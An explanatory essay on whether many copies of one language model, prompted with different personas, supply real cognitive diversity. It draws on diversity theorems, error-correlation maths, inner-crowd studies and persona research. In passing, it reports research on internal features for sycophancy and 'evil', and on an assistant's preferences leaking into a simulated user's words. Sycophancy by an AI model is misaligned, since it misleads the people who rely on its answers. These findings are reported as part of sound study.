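# Whether one model simulating many personas supplies genuine cognitive diversity

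## Why the question arises and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A company that trains one can run as many copies as its computers can handle, and AI companies now use these copies for research. Each copy works as an agent, meaning it can run code, read documents and send messages as well as write. Whoever starts a copy can also tell it to act as a particular character, such as a sceptic, a physicist or a beginner. Researchers disagree about whether a thousand copies with different characters work like a varied team or like the same researcher repeated.

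A mathematical project of September 2026 shows the scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that about 10,000 agents, all running on one unreleased model, had worked at the same time on a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without bound in a finite time. About 88 hours after the first agent started, the agents produced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gave an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million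 dollars, and traced much of the method to earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Ten thousand identically trained agents might easily have all tried the same thing, so OpenAI varied the task. It asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite, encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and later shared each group's most useful findings with the others. Its account does not mention assigning characters to the agents. It also does not include a comparison run in which every group had the same instructions, so we cannot tell how much the variation helped. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* summarises interviews with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who attributed less than a tenth of the success to the use of many agents and most of the rest to the strength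 of the model. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

### How a model produces text

A model consists of a fixed recipe for computation and a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights, which store whatever the model has learned, from facts to habits of reasoning. A copy is one running instance of the model. A company makes another by loading the same weights onto more computers.

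Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A copy's context is the text it has before it at a given moment, including everything it has written so far. From the context c and the weights θ, the copy computes p(x | c, θ), the probability that the next token is x, for every possible token x. It then picks one token, adds it to the context and starts again.

During pre-training, developers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model better predicts the next token in a huge collection of books, articles, code and web discussions. The result is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give examples of how much this prediction requires. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, while David secretly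 wants the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them believes and wants. The paper uses "persona" to mean a character that a model can simulate in this way, and a model learns a great many of them in pre-training.

A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its weights towards replies they judge helpful and accurate. To build a reasoning system, they also reward the model for reaching correct answers to mathematics or programming problems after long written working. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the base model could already simulate, though they are unsure how completely this describes the behaviour of AI assistants.

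A persona prompt changes a model's context but not its weights. If the context opens with "You are a careful logician", every later probability also depends on those words, and continuations that would suit a careful logician become more likely. Prompting can also turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment that did this with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully.

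Chance also plays a part. A copy need not take the likeliest token; it usually draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and engineers can flatten or sharpen the odds with a setting known as the temperature. The model first computes a score zᵢ for each candidate token i. The temperature T then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 2 the first has 51 per cent and the third has 19, while at T = 0.5 the first has 87 per cent and the third less than 2. A higher temperature makes rare choices more common but never changes the candidates' order, which is fixed by the weights and the context.

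### What two copies share and where they differ

The text a copy of a model writes depends on its weights θ, its context c and its random draws r. Two copies of the same model have the same θ but can differ in c and r.

Even so, two copies with identical prompts rarely write identical text. Random sampling gives one copy a different word, which enters its context and slightly shifts the probabilities of every later word. An hour into a research task, the copies may differ widely because one has read a paper that the other never opened, or has seen an experiment fail. In ordinary use, this experience does not change the weights. It stays in the context, or in notes and files that the copy can read again. When OpenAI introduced a further-trained version of its model partway through the Navier–Stokes effort, it moved its agents to the new weights, so they still shared the same weights after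 the upgrade.

The people who run the copies can leave the differences between them to random draws, or they can widen those differences by writing persona prompts or assigning starting directions, which are lines of research rather than characters. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes giving nine copies of one model different starting directions to keep them from all pursuing near-identical ideas. In practice, personas and directions overlap, since an instruction to think like a physicist also suggests which tools to try. If an experiment changes both together, researchers cannot tell which one caused the effect.

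Human colleagues differ in their schooling, memories and past failures before anyone gives them an instruction. Copies of a model all have the same training, so any difference in how they think has to come from the context or from random sampling. The dispute over personas is about how far a few sentences of context can change the habits that come from their shared weights.

### Why duplicated work is a serious cost

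AI companies already run copies in large numbers. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, without specifying whether they all ran on one model. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once by mid-October, and over a tenth had sixteen or more.

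OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. The company also wants to use it on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, suggests that thousands of parallel agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a larger scenario, analysed by Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research, with thousands or millions of copies of a system as good as a top human scientist. The copies would work in a field where he thinks the people behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits".

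People currently supply part of the variety in such work. OpenAI said in September that its staff still set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. By October its agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23 per cent in March, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* listed research judgment among their continuing weaknesses. As long as people choose the directions, a team of copies can get variety from them, but if the copies choose, that variety has to come from somewhere else.

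It also has to assume that additional copies do additional work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why they may not. Duplicating a factory doubles the output of goods, but duplicating a research team's work adds no new discovery, because everyone can use the first one. More researchers speed up progress only to the extent that someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. Copies have an advantage in combining results, since they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. It is less obvious that their common starting point helps with dividing the research into different tasks.

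Economists express the loss with a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. In the usual formula, N researchers working in parallel contribute as much as N^λ researchers would if none of them got in another's way. Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those values are close to the figures for human teams, and they imply that a hundred times as many agents would do the work about 10 to 25 times as fast. Because λ includes duplicated effort and every other loss from working in parallel, Ord's estimate doesn't show how much of the loss a more varied team could recover.

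A log of a real run in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) shows agents duplicating work. Four agents worked on libexpat, a software library for reading XML files, and shared their attempts and notes. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and neither of the second versions improved the best score. The first duplication happened before either agent could see the other's attempt. Before the second, one agent had posted a note claiming the feature, but the other would have learned of the claim only by rereading that note. Two human programmers with the same list of obvious next steps could duplicate work in the same way. The log is therefore better evidence of the effort duplication wastes than of its cause, and a team might reduce duplication through better coordination without making its members think differently.

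### Three views of the matter

The most hopeful view is that personas supply cognitive diversity. A model trained on the writing of very many people can simulate many kinds of thinker, and a persona prompt selects one. Copies of the model with well-chosen personas could then approach a problem in as many ways as a community of researchers.

Sceptics answer that personas change only how a model talks. The logician and the beginner run on the same weights, so they share the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) applies this to self-criticism, arguing that a model reviewing its own answer draws on the same probability distribution that produced the mistake.

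Others think that fast repeated trials reduce the need for variety. When each attempt takes little time or money and a verifier, such as a software test or a proof checker, can separate good proposals from bad ones, similar workers may succeed by trying many times and building on earlier results. Anthropic raises this possibility, suggesting that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "taste", the researcher's sense of which ideas are likely to work.

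## What cognitive diversity is and how it can be measured

Optimists and sceptics about personas both appeal to cognitive diversity. The usual definition comes from the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled problem solvers with different perspectives and heuristics in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that a solver's perspective is how it represents the possible solutions, and its heuristic is how it searches through them.

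A change of perspective can make a problem easier. In one game, two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people find this awkward to play. But if a player writes the numbers in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game becomes noughts and crosses. Two players who both see the square can still have different heuristics. One may begin by blocking the opponent's lines, while the other looks for a move that threatens two lines at once.

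People can differ in other ways without differing in how they think about a problem. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, which announced the study, distinguished the diversity in the model from differences of race, gender, age or life experience. A Brazilian and a Norwegian engineer have different identities, but if they learned the same design method from the same textbook, they may look for a better bridge in the same way. Two economists can hold opposite opinions about the minimum wage and test them with the same regression on the same data. Two reviewers may differ in wording, with one calling a sample "insufficient" and the other calling it "far too small". In people, these differences often accompany cognitive ones, because people with different lives tend to learn different methods. A persona prompt immediately changes the stated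 identity and usually the wording, so neither change is good evidence that the copy of the model now represents the problem or searches for solutions differently.

### Why a varied group can beat a group of the best

Hong and Page's best-known claim is that a randomly chosen group can solve a problem better than a group of the best individual solvers. They supported it with a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues rebuilt in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The simulation has 2,000 points arranged in a ring, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each point stands for a possible answer, with higher points being better. An agent is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, so there are 1,320 possible agents. The agent (12, 4, 5) checks the point 12 steps ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then does the same with 4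 and 5, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher point. An agent's score is the average height it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

The agents in a group take turns. One climbs until it gets stuck, the next continues from there, and this repeats until no agent can improve on the answer. Grim and colleagues compared nine random agents with the nine highest scorers on 1,000 different rings. The random group reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for the high scorers, and did better on 97.6 per cent of the rings.

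The high scorers lost because they were too alike. On one ring, the best nine included (12, 4, 5), (12, 5, 4), (5, 12, 4) and (4, 5, 12), which are the same three steps in different orders. If one of these agents is stuck at a point, so are the other three. The nine used only five of the twelve step lengths, whereas nine random agents use about eleven on average. An agent with a mediocre score and an unusual step can therefore add more to such a group than another high scorer.

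Hong and Page also gave a theorem. Let X be a finite set of possible solutions, V(x) the value of solution x, and x* the best solution. An agent is a function φ that takes each starting point x to the point φ(x) where the agent stops. The theorem has four conditions:

- An agent never makes things worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and it gains nothing by starting again from where it stopped, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
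- The problem is hard enough that every agent fails to reach x* from at least one starting point.
- The agents are diverse, in that at every point except x* at least one of them can find an improvement.
- A single agent has the highest average score.

If these conditions hold, then with probability one there are numbers N and N₁, with N₁ no larger than N, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn agents outperforms the best N₁ agents from a random draw of N. The draws allow repeats, so a group can contain several copies of the same agent.

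The mathematician Abigail Thompson illustrates the proof with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Each face stands for one of six agents, and agent 1 is the best. Fifty rolls give a group of fifty that almost certainly includes all six agents. This group can stop only at x*, since at any other point one of its members can find an improvement. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times, agent 1 will come up well over a thousand times, so the best fifty agents will all be copies of agent 1. A second copy can't move from the point where the first one stopped, so fifty copies do no better than one, which sometimes fails to reach x*.

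### Thompson's criticism and the replies

Thompson thinks the theorem is close to trivial, because it assumes that the full set of agents always succeeds and that any agent alone sometimes fails, then concludes that the full set does better. She also found an error in the original condition, which required only that some agent move away from each point short of the best one. If two solutions have the same value, agents can move back and forth between them without improving, and she built a counterexample of this kind with four solutions and three agents. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem.

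Thompson also objects to applying the theorem. The proof needs N and N₁ to be large compared with the number of distinct agents, so an employer using it would have to hire dozens of clones of the same applicant. This is less of a problem for language models, because AI companies can copy them. Thompson also points out that ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people probably wouldn't. The proof likewise assumes that a second copy adds nothing to the first, but with random sampling, a second copy of a language model may well solve a problem that the first one failed. Fifty copies of a language model therefore fall somewhere between fifty copies of Thompson's painting algorithm and fifty people in how much they add to one another.

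Thompson also reran the simulation and argued that the random group won because it was random, not because it was diverse. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. To test her explanation, she built groups with the highest possible diversity score, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though he valued her discussion of randomness. Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), defended the original interpretation and blamed the disagreement on how people measure diversity. Thompson had used Hong and Page's own measure, which compares two agents position by position. It gives (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) the maximum score because no position matches, even though both agents use the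 same three steps and get stuck in the same places. Grim and colleagues instead measured coverage, meaning how many of the available steps a group has between its members. Groups built without random selection to maximise coverage clearly beat random groups, which is good evidence against Thompson's explanation. Persona studies also risk a misleading diversity score, since workers can score as highly diverse and still fail at the same point.

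Other critics accept the proof but doubt that it applies widely. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, call it a weak existence claim, because it shows that suitable group sizes exist without showing that any particular team has such a size. They also found that nearly half of the random groups in the simulation contained every possible step. Those groups won by trying every step, which is rarely possible in research.

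The simulation also leaves little room for expertise. The heights on a random ring have no pattern, so an agent that does well on one ring has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues changed this by setting random heights only at intervals and joining them with slopes, which gave neighbouring answers similar values. The same agents then tended to do well on ring after ring. Once the random heights were spaced more than about four points apart on average, the groups of high scorers won narrowly, scoring 0.760 against 0.756 for the random groups at an average gap of six. When agents could choose from a much wider range of steps, the random groups moved ahead again. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) presents a theorem in which ability beats diversity under revised assumptions.

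Diversity can beat ability, depending on the problem and on which tools the group's members lack. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* applies Hong and Page's result to AI agents, arguing that the mechanism isn't specific to humans. That seems right, but the theorem starts with a pool of agents that already get stuck in different places. The dispute is over whether persona prompts can turn copies of one model into such a pool.

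### Counting independent workers

Researchers could count the step lengths in the simulation because they had written the agents. They usually can't list the heuristics of a person or a language model, but they can see which questions each gets wrong. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, calls a group diverse when its members' errors are weakly correlated. He distinguishes this from the spread of their estimates. If one forecaster's estimates are always ten points higher than another's, the two never agree, but their errors rise and fall together, so averaging their estimates does little good.

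The error correlation, ρ, measures how closely the errors of two workers move together from problem to problem. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step. Suppose N workers each estimate some quantity, and each worker's error has mean zero and variance σ². Suppose also that every pair of workers has the same correlation ρ, so that the covariance of any two errors is ρσ². The variance of their average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

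Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

If M workers were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/M. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for M gives the effective number of workers:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. A hundred copies have an effective number of 100/50.5, or about 2, when ρ = 0.5, and 100/10.9, or about 9, when ρ = 0.1.

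| Copies | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

At ρ = 0.5, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing, while lowering ρ to 0.1 would make the original 100 equivalent to more than four times as many independent workers as before. This is the strongest mathematical reason to want personas that really think differently.

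A lower ρ does not always make the average more accurate. Suppose the error of each copy has a shared part with variance 5 and a private part with variance 5. Then σ² is 10, ρ is 0.5, and the average of a hundred copies has a variance of 5.05. Now suppose that personas raise the private variance to 45. The correlation falls to 0.1 and the effective number rises from 2 to 9, but the variance of the average rises to 5.45 because the personas added noise without reducing the shared error. Accuracy therefore has to be reported alongside any drop in correlation.

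The formula also leaves out any bias that all the workers share. If every copy overestimates by b, the average overestimates by b too. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, write the mean squared error of a group as the sum of two terms, b² and σ² divided by the effective number, and more copies can shrink only the second.

### How copies can share mistakes without talking

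In human groups, errors often become correlated because people listen to one another. Copies of a model can have highly correlated errors even when no copy has access to another's output. The weights and the prompt give every copy the same probability pₖ of answering question k correctly. Each copy makes its own random draws, so the copies succeed or fail independently on any one question. But pₖ varies from question to question, so if one copy fails, pₖ is probably low and the other copies will probably fail too.

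Fortuna and Bertalanič give the resulting correlation as

ρ = Var(pₖ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

where p̄ is the average of pₖ over all the questions. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance on half the questions and a 10 per cent chance on the rest. Its average is 50 per cent, the variance of pₖ is 0.16, and ρ is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. Two copies that never exchange a word would then have strongly correlated results. If pₖ were 50 per cent on every question, the average would be the same and ρ would be zero.

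Some of this correlation would appear in any group, because some questions are hard for everybody. A high ρ between copies is therefore not enough to show that their shared training caused it. To test that, researchers need to give the same questions to different models or to people and check whether their errors are less correlated than the copies' errors.

### Averaging judgements and finding one good idea

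The effective number describes how well a group does when it averages its members' answers. A forecasting team might work this way, and every member's error affects the average. A team looking for a proof or a drug needs only one member to find it, as long as somebody can recognise that it works. The other members' failed attempts use time and money but don't make the result worse.

For finding, the usual measure is pass@N, the share of problems on which at least one of N attempts is correct. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

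1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of success on every problem, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 99.4 per cent of the time. For copies of one model, that chance varies between problems, and pass@N, the share of problems solved by at least one of N attempts, cannot exceed the share on which a single attempt has some chance of success.

A high pass@N helps only if the team has a verifier to pick out the correct attempt. Voting is a poor substitute. Suppose that on some question each copy gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. Ten copies have a 97 per cent chance of producing the right answer at least once, but the wrong answer becomes more certain to win as more copies vote. Hong and Page's agents don't have this problem. They can always tell whether a new point is higher than the old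 one, which amounts to having a perfect verifier.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the gap between finding a right answer and choosing it, using 13 fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3 per cent of the time, while at least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4 per cent of the problems. Voting among copies that answered directly recovered almost none of that difference. Most models had to answer before giving their reasoning, which probably lowered their scores, so the gap matters more than the scores themselves.

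The same pattern appeared on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6 per cent of the time, and the average of 30 copies did so 33.4 per cent of the time. But on 57.3 per cent of the problems, at least one of the 30 copies came that close. On many problems, then, the group produced a good estimate but its average was not close, and it had no way to identify the good estimate.

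*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, summarises earlier research on human groups, which suggests that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity and ability matters more on hard technical problems. That fits Noam Brown's view that the model's strength mattered most in the Navier–Stokes project. Diversity can still be useful in research, because a strong solver can spend a hundred attempts on the wrong approach.

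### Asking the same person again

One person answering the same question twice is a useful comparison for one model simulating many personas. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people to estimate facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then asked them to guess again. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy. When the second guess came immediately, the gain was about a tenth of what a guess from a different person would have added. After three weeks, it was about a third.

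These fractions translate roughly into correlations. If the errors in two guesses have correlation ρ, averaging the guesses removes (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance, or half if the errors are independent. If different people's errors were independent, getting a tenth of the gain from another person's guess would mean that ρ was about 0.9 for immediate second guesses, and getting a third would mean that it was about 0.67 after three weeks. Different people share some errors, so the true correlations within one person would be somewhat higher.

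Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make a person's second guess more independent of the first. They told people to suppose that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and then answer again. This helped more than repeating the question. It is perhaps the closest human equivalent of a persona prompt, because the instruction changes what people consider but not what they know.

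*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses from three competitions that offered prizes. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, and the improvement was larger when time had passed between the guesses. But averaging many guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people. The effective number for one person's guesses levelled off at about 2, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5.

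Fortuna and Bertalanič compare copies of one model to this "crowd within". The comparison fits copies that have the same prompt, but it may understate what a persona can do. A person who guesses again can draw only on one life's knowledge, while a model has learned from the writing of millions of people and may not use most of it in its default answer. The comparison may also overstate what a persona can do, because a person forgets the first guess and learns new things over three weeks, whereas a copy with a new prompt has the same weights.

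### Three tests of genuine diversity

Genuine diversity among personas may mean any of three things, and personas could have one without the others.

Cognitive diversity may mean that personas differ from one another as people do. To test this, researchers can ask a group of people and a group of personas the same questions and compare the patterns in their answers. People vary along many dimensions, so someone's views on one subject only partly predict their views on another. Personas that varied only in how confident they sounded would fail this test, even if their answers looked different. Personas that passed would be useful for simulating a population, but they might still all miss the same step in a proof.

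People who say that personas supply cognitive diversity may mean that the personas make different mistakes. A test of this would compare copies of the model with personas to the same number of copies without them, on the same questions. To pass, the copies with personas should make less correlated errors, and their average or vote should be more accurate. Without the accuracy requirement, personas that answered at random would pass.

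Cognitive diversity may also mean that personas reach solutions that the default model does not. This sense matters most for research and is the easiest to measure incorrectly, because a model without a persona also finds more solutions when it has more attempts. The model therefore needs the same number of attempts, computing budget and verifier with and without personas. Researchers should also test any hint in the persona on its own, for example by comparing "You are a physicist who thinks in terms of energy" with "Consider the energy".

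## The case that one model contains many minds

The hopeful view of personas starts from the way a model learns to predict text. The argument has five steps:

1. To predict text by many authors, a model has to represent what each of them knows, believes and intends.
2. Training therefore builds models of many authors into a single set of weights.
3. A prompt can select among them.
4. A prompt selects ways of thinking as well as opinions and style.
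5. One model can therefore supply the variety of many thinkers.

A model might learn what physicists believe without learning how they work, in which case the argument fails at the fourth step. It might also learn many ways of working that all fail on the same problems, so the conclusion could be false even if the first four steps are true.

### Learning about authors from their writing

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then shape the text they produce. For example, a model might have to continue the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so the model can't rely on what most people would say. It has to predict what else a person with this belief would write.

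Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, a third believed another set, B, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on the articles and had it write new ones. Of these, 31 per cent fitted an A author, 33 per cent fitted a B author, and the other 36 per cent fitted only an author who believed both sets. The network had learned to write each article as a single author would, although the encyclopedia as a whole contained contradictions.

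He could also identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article, using a simple classifier that was 98 per cent accurate. When he set the internal state to the average for A articles, the network wrote as an A author 89 per cent of the time.

Something similar happens with real writing. In an experiment Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 neurons came to track whether a reviewer was pleased, and predicted high or low ratings with 92 per cent accuracy. Forcing its value up or down made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

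These experiments support the first two steps in a limited form. Andreas describes the findings as "narrow slices" of beliefs and intentions, useful for specific tasks. His encyclopedia had just three kinds of author, who differed only in which statements they believed. With millions of real authors, a model can learn traits that many people share, such as confidence, hostility or medical training, and combine them as the text requires, which is more efficient than learning each author separately.

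Some of the evidence that Marks and colleagues collect suggests that characters share traits. They cite Chen and colleagues, who found patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and broke down the pattern for "evil" into parts such as insults and conspiracy theories. If models build characters from common parts, they can produce far more characters than there were authors. But a simulated physicist and a simulated chemist would then have many parts in common, and a fault in any of those would affect both.

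Writing also leaves out much of the thinking behind it. A published proof rarely records the approaches its author abandoned, so a model can become good at predicting proofs without learning how that author decided what to try next. Andreas also points out that planning programs often search through branching possibilities for as long as a problem requires, while a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more computation, and today's reasoning models do this at great length.

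### What a prompt can change

Andreas gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, then explained why this was wrong. Changing a few words changed the belief the model gave Pat, though the correct physics was available to the model in both versions.

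Training can have the same effect. Marks and colleagues describe a model that began to state that the United States has 38 states after further training on old-fashioned bird names. Their explanation is that someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the model also adopted other beliefs such a person would hold, even though the extra training hadn't taught them.

Pat and the nineteenth-century character both know less than the model does, but a research team needs personas that can do more than the default. The best early evidence that personas can do this comes from TruthfulQA, a test by Lin and colleagues that Andreas also discusses. They chose questions that the internet's most common answer gets wrong, such as those about urban legends. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful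 "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 per cent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 per cent. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions.

The professor prompt therefore brought out correct answers that the model had learned but didn't give by default, changing the substance of its output as well as the style. The prompt also included an explicit statement that the author wanted to be truthful, so the professor's character may have contributed little. The benefit came from one better prompt rather than from variety. Ten copies with the Professor Smith prompt would all have benefited, and they might still have shared the errors in the remaining 42 per cent of answers.

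Social scientists have prompted language models to answer as particular people would. Argyle and colleagues simulated survey samples in 2023, and in 2024 Park and colleagues simulated about 1,000 people using interviews with them. When simulated answers match real ones, the match is evidence that a prompt can select a person's opinions. It is weaker evidence about ways of thinking, because two people can agree on every question in a survey and still try different approaches to a proof.

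### Whether a prompt selects a way of thinking

Andreas argues only for limited versions of the first three steps, and warns that his claims don't make models human-like in any general sense. Marks and colleagues, who credit the idea to Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues, and others, go somewhat further. They compare a base model to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters, and they include goals, beliefs and dispositions in a persona as well as writing style. But they use the comparison to predict how one assistant will behave, which is a different question from whether a group of personas could solve problems that a single persona can't.

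Another account describes the base model as a simulator. The model supplies the rules by which text unfolds, much as physics supplies the rules by which planets move, and the prompt supplies the starting conditions. A character, on this account, can have any goal and any level of skill up to the model's own. This account comes closest to reaching the fourth step, since a model can hardly simulate a capable planner without doing some planning, but it doesn't follow that two simulated planners would plan differently.

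Marks and colleagues give the example of a character in a novel who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may really believe that water boils at 50°C. In the second case, giving the line to a chemist instead of a cook wouldn't correct it, because the author doesn't know the right figure. Marks and colleagues use the example to explain why AI assistants make strange mistakes, but it also applies to a team of personas simulated by one model. The personas can disagree about anything on which the model has learned several views, but they can't correct a mistake that they all share.

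Personas may not be fully separate from one another either. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. The base model from which Anthropic had developed it usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances across 50 versions of the message. The assistant's preferences had apparently carried over into the user's words. If preferences can carry over between personas, habits of reasoning might too, although the experiment didn't test for that.

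### Several perspectives in one chain of thought

The strongest claim that a model uses internal variety comes from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026). In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, they argue that the long chains of thought that reasoning models write resemble a discussion among people with different personalities and expertise. They think this "society of thought" helps explain why reasoning models are more accurate.

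Researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary assistant models, including DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model as DeepSeek-R1. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked the written reasoning for question-and-answer passages and shifts of perspective. After adjustment for length, the share of responses with question-and-answer passages was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and the share with shifts of perspective was about 21 points higher. Both behaviours were more common on harder problems.

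On one organic chemistry problem, the judge identified five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions and another who was good at recalling similar reactions. It found only one in DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, which contained no self-questioning and ended with a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues checked the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers, and it assigned words to the right person 82 per cent of the time when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show whether the judge would divide one person's thinking into several characters. It might, because a mathematician working alone also asks questions, objects and changes approach.

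In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues intervened directly in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. One feature they found was for expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They tested its effect on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 problems, strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Pushing it the other way reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

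It is less clear that different perspectives produced the gain. Strengthening the feature also made the model compare its result with the target almost six more times per problem. Kim and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the effect to this checking and similar strategies, but their statistical analysis doesn't show that varied perspectives account for the rest. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening random features unrelated to conversation. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems to come from something particular to surprise, perhaps because a model that has just written "Oh!" is likely to reconsider.

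The intervention also activated a wider range of features linked to personality and expertise, even after adjustment for length. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence of greater internal diversity. But their examples include features for informal expressions of frustration and for sensational themes in stories, which are unlikely to help with arithmetic and seem to reflect differences in tone more than in problem-solving method.

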